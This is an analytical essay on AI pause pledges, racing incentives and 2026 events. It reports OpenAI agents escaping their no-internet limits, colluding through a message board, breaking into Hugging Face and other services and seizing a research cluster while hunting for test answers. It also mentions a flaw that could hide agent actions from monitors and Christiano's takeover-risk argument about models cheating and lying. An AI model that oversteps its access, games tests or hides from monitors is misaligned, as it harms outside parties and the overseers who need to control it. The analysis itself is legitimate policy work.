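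In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted a pause that all the main developers joined and that outsiders could verify. They asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. No leading company paused. In May Google said it was training its next model, Gemini, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. The letter offered no way for one company to check that another had stopped, so even a developer that wanted a joint pause had little reason to expect one.

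In September 2023, Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. The pledge lasted two years and five months, until a new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic never announced a pause under the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

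That change makes Anthropic's restraint depend on the gap between the leading developers, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. The promise is now weakest in a close race, which is when the danger is greatest in that model. Competition was clearly a cause of the change, though Anthropic could also argue that if it stopped alone, a less careful company would take the lead.

In a newer promise, made in September 2026, OpenAI said it would slow or stop the development or release of its own systems if it finds it can't safeguard them sufficiently. The promise doesn't mention rivals, and OpenAI again decides for itself whether the condition is met.

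### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to test how well they could attack software. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. Many copies of it worked on separate tasks as agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. The copies were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

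The agents were trying to pass the tests and looked for the answers elsewhere. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Many agents already had an answer they could have submitted. They kept going because they had read about a stricter marking scheme online and mistook it for OpenAI's. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores.

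According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents took part. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they got into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. They then took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, although OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

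An OpenAI agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and late that month an internal team noticed both the access and the messages between agents. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared software service, the security team opened an investigation, closed one weakness and later rebuilt the service. But the people leading that work didn't know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and messaging each other again. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

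So OpenAI had grounds to stop more than six weeks before the attack. The tests continued because the people who could have stopped them hadn't put the facts together, not because OpenAI had weighed those grounds against the drawbacks of delay. The models of racing assume that each player knows when it is taking a dangerous step, and in this case OpenAI didn't.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

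On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

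OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in, but it also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities in its own safety rules. The pause was narrow. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research or all training, and that no customer products were paused.

The Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. On 31 August Anthropic said, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cyber tests involving outside systems and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic had announced no such pause in the 29 months when it was pledged to pause, but it paused six months after dropping the pledge, which suggests that the break-ins influenced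 it more than the pledge did.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with most other work in which they could use tools. It resumed training and internal use of these models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India dated it to 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause.

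During that pause, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| Pledge or pause | Start | Cause | Scope | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter promise | 2018 | Fear of a late race without time for safety | OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project close to AGI | OpenAI has never invoked it |
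| Call for a six-month pause | March 2023 | Fear that AI was advancing faster than anyone could control | All training beyond GPT-4, at every laboratory | No leading company joined |
| Anthropic's pledge | September 2023 | Fear that abilities would outrun safeguards | Training of more powerful models | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, citing competitors |
| OpenAI's summer pause | After the July break-in | Hugging Face and Astra's possible cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks later |
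| OpenAI's largest planned run | On hold by 18 August 2026 | The same | One very large training run | 28 August 2026 |
| Anthropic's pause | Summer 2026 | Break-ins by its own models | Outside cyber tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Training resumed after several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | 20 September 2026 | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and most tool use for the most capable models | 1 October 2026 |
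| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September 2026 | The model overstepped its authority in tests | Public release only | Not known |

#### Training, testing and release

Pausing training delays the next advance, so it comes closest to leaving the gun on the table. Withholding a release does much less, because the company still has the finished model and may keep using it for its own research, and its rivals know that. It also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led it.

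Halting tests removed an immediate danger, because the worst incidents of the summer happened during tests. But developers test models to find out what safeguards they need, so a company that keeps training without testing may end up with a more dangerous model that it understands less well. OpenAI moved its safety work to the new, more secure systems first, which suggests that it saw this problem.

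Unlike the people in the gun room, OpenAI stopped only to fix its security and always meant to continue. The pause ended because the company judged the repairs good enough, and no rival had to break an agreement. The half-lives calculated earlier therefore don't apply to a pause like this.

### Did the pauses come in time?

The summer pauses came after the harm. OpenAI took 55 days from the first forbidden internet access to understand what was happening. In September it seems to have stopped work on the same day, and it said it had contained the incident. By its own account, then, OpenAI had become much quicker to react. It acted at an even earlier stage with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving the model before it could reach the public and do harm there.

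The harm may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to stop without waiting for anyone else. Each had seen its own models attack outsiders, which damaged its reputation and created possible legal trouble, and OpenAI had lost control of some of its own machines. A danger to the developer itself gives a company a selfish reason to hold back, whatever its rivals do.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Tan predicted that a warning shot wouldn't slow the race by itself, and OpenAI did slow down, which counts against a strict reading of the prediction. But it slowed only for weeks, mainly to prevent accidents that would hurt OpenAI itself. Nothing in this record shows a company letting rivals gain on it because of the risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone alike, which is the case Tan's model covers.

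The continuing burden of security and monitoring may matter more than the pauses, because a company that keeps these measures accepts a small permanent disadvantage against its rivals. OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Its monitors are supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work.

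It's harder for outsiders to know whether the repairs worked. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Reuters reports that OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the new defences, and that it fixed several previously unknown flaws they found. A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, had also found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

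Rivals couldn't have coordinated around OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't describe the resumption in detail until 23 October, so the pause had been over for three weeks before rivals read about it, and they had little to respond to. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, slow news like this undermines stopping. No other developer announced that it was stopping because OpenAI had. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but it followed Anthropic's own accidents.

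### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on the industry to slow down. One of his reasons was that since about the summer, AI systems at Anthropic had been doing more and more of the development of their successors. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed having outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate how fast it advanced, and having governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever others did.

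Sam Altman agreed within an hour, according to an opinion piece on Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman also promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. But ETV Bharat, an Indian news service, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

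So the only commitment a rival matched was about inspection, and nobody promised to go more slowly. The inspection commitment is still worth something, because evaluators inside a company might one day be able to confirm to its competitors that it had stopped. They would need permission to report to rivals or to a body that rivals trust.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on super intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It includes companies that had promised nothing after Amodei's essay, but it sets no limit on speed and no condition under which a company must stop.

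Company leaders have kept issuing warnings without offering to slow down. In November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage, wrote that people could lose control of self-improving AI and that the whole industry would probably have to depart from its "default path". According to a later Common Dreams article, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated an international deal with China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place.

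AI companies may be warning about the technology without pausing because each is in a trust dilemma and would slow down if the others did. Or they may be issuing warnings because these are good publicity and require no sacrifice. They would say the same things in either case. A binding offer to slow down if named rivals did the same would distinguish the two explanations, but no leading company has yet made one.

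### The case against slowing down

Trump is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. When a reporter asked him about it the day after Amodei's essay came out, he said that America was ahead of China and should stay there, that "Whoever wins AI wins," and that critics were bringing up things that would never happen. A day later he said that the only control AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, and that what he called a conspiracy against AI pleased only China.

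This position is consistent if AI is both decisive and fairly safe. Trump treats it as obvious that AI is decisive and dismisses doubts about its safety. The people building the technology mostly agree that it is decisive but think it is much more dangerous than he does, so they disagree with him about racing.

Vice President JD Vance raised a different objection, calling the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. A leading company can benefit from rules that keep its rivals from catching up, and Amodei's proposal to coordinate the industry's pace could have that effect. The suspicion applies less to Amodei's first step, because outside evaluators would watch Anthropic itself.

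Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the lead held by American laboratories was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead may well help against those models, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because the models that attacked it came from an American laboratory.

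Other opponents argue that a pause would delay AI's benefits. Some people who distrust the companies don't believe in the danger that a pause is supposed to prevent. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, says that superintelligence isn't coming and that the risk comes from the people who control the software. Someone who agrees with her might still want strict rules on surveillance and automated warfare, but would see little point in a pause on training.

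### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Any agreement among American companies leaves China out, so a lasting slowdown would probably need the two governments to talk, which they have begun to do. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to make the dialogue a standing arrangement and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round is set for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

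The channel addresses the danger that one government will mistake an AI agent's intrusion for a deliberate attack. Over the summer, one of OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom AFP quotes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how the US or China could assure the other, after a similar incident between them, that no deliberate attack was under way. A government that expected sabotage might be especially quick to assume that one was.

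To be useful, the channel needs details that the governments haven't published. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident had to be before one government warned the other. A government also can't pass on a warning before it receives one, and OpenAI took until 20 July to find out what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

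Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations on its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor this, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation. Three days before the meeting, the American government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

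The promised exchange was separate from the summit. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 24 November, still described the next dialogue as due that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* had reported that both sides had confirmed the 27th. It isn't clear whether the meeting took place, since no news report seems to have confirmed that the governments held or postponed it.

A slowdown was not on the agenda, even if they met. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that anything like an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, though he thought Trump's confidence in America's lead made him freer to approve talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees the close race as an obstacle, because China is near enough to believe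 it can catch up.

### Slowing down now to be able to brake later

Paul Christiano made a different kind of case for slowing down in three public lectures in November 2026. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and he headed safety at the American government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, but he gave the lectures in his own name.

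Christiano expects progress to speed up sharply within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, increasingly by cheating, lying and manipulating people. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, and he calls the available fixes promising but partial. Developers may therefore have to stop when progress is fastest and their models are hardest to trust. Stopping then would take security, governance and risk management that don't yet exist, so he thinks companies should probably slow down now while they build them.

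He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take full control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes that it is much lower in practice. He thinks the risk is high within three years and already meaningful within six to twelve months. He says any such number is an opinion, because no quantitative model or comparable set of past events supports it.

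The events of 2026 support his argument about brakes better than they support his probabilities. OpenAI missed the warning signs for more than six weeks. If research ran five times as fast, a lapse of the same length would cover about eight months of progress at the present rate. A developer that paused would also fall further behind, because a rival working at that speed would gain the equivalent of 55 days during an 11-day pause.

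A company could object that its lead is limited and should be saved for the end, when AI can help with safety research. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a healthy lead for safety depends on this. But a lead saved for later is useful only if the company can stop when the time comes. Suppose a company is six months ahead and, without preparation, has a 30 per cent chance of stopping at the right moment. On average, it gets 1.8 months of use from its lead. If it gives up two months now to prepare, and this raises the chance to 80 per cent, it gets an average of 3.2 months of use from the remaining four. Giving up the two months is the better choice as long as it raises the chance above 45 per cent.

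The calculation assumes that the company has two months to spare and uses them to prepare. A company with a smaller lead would fall behind before it finished preparing, so it would need its rivals to slow down as well. Christiano's proposals include shared safety standards and international coordination to control the risk. By late November, the companies and governments had agreed on auditors and a channel for reporting accidents.
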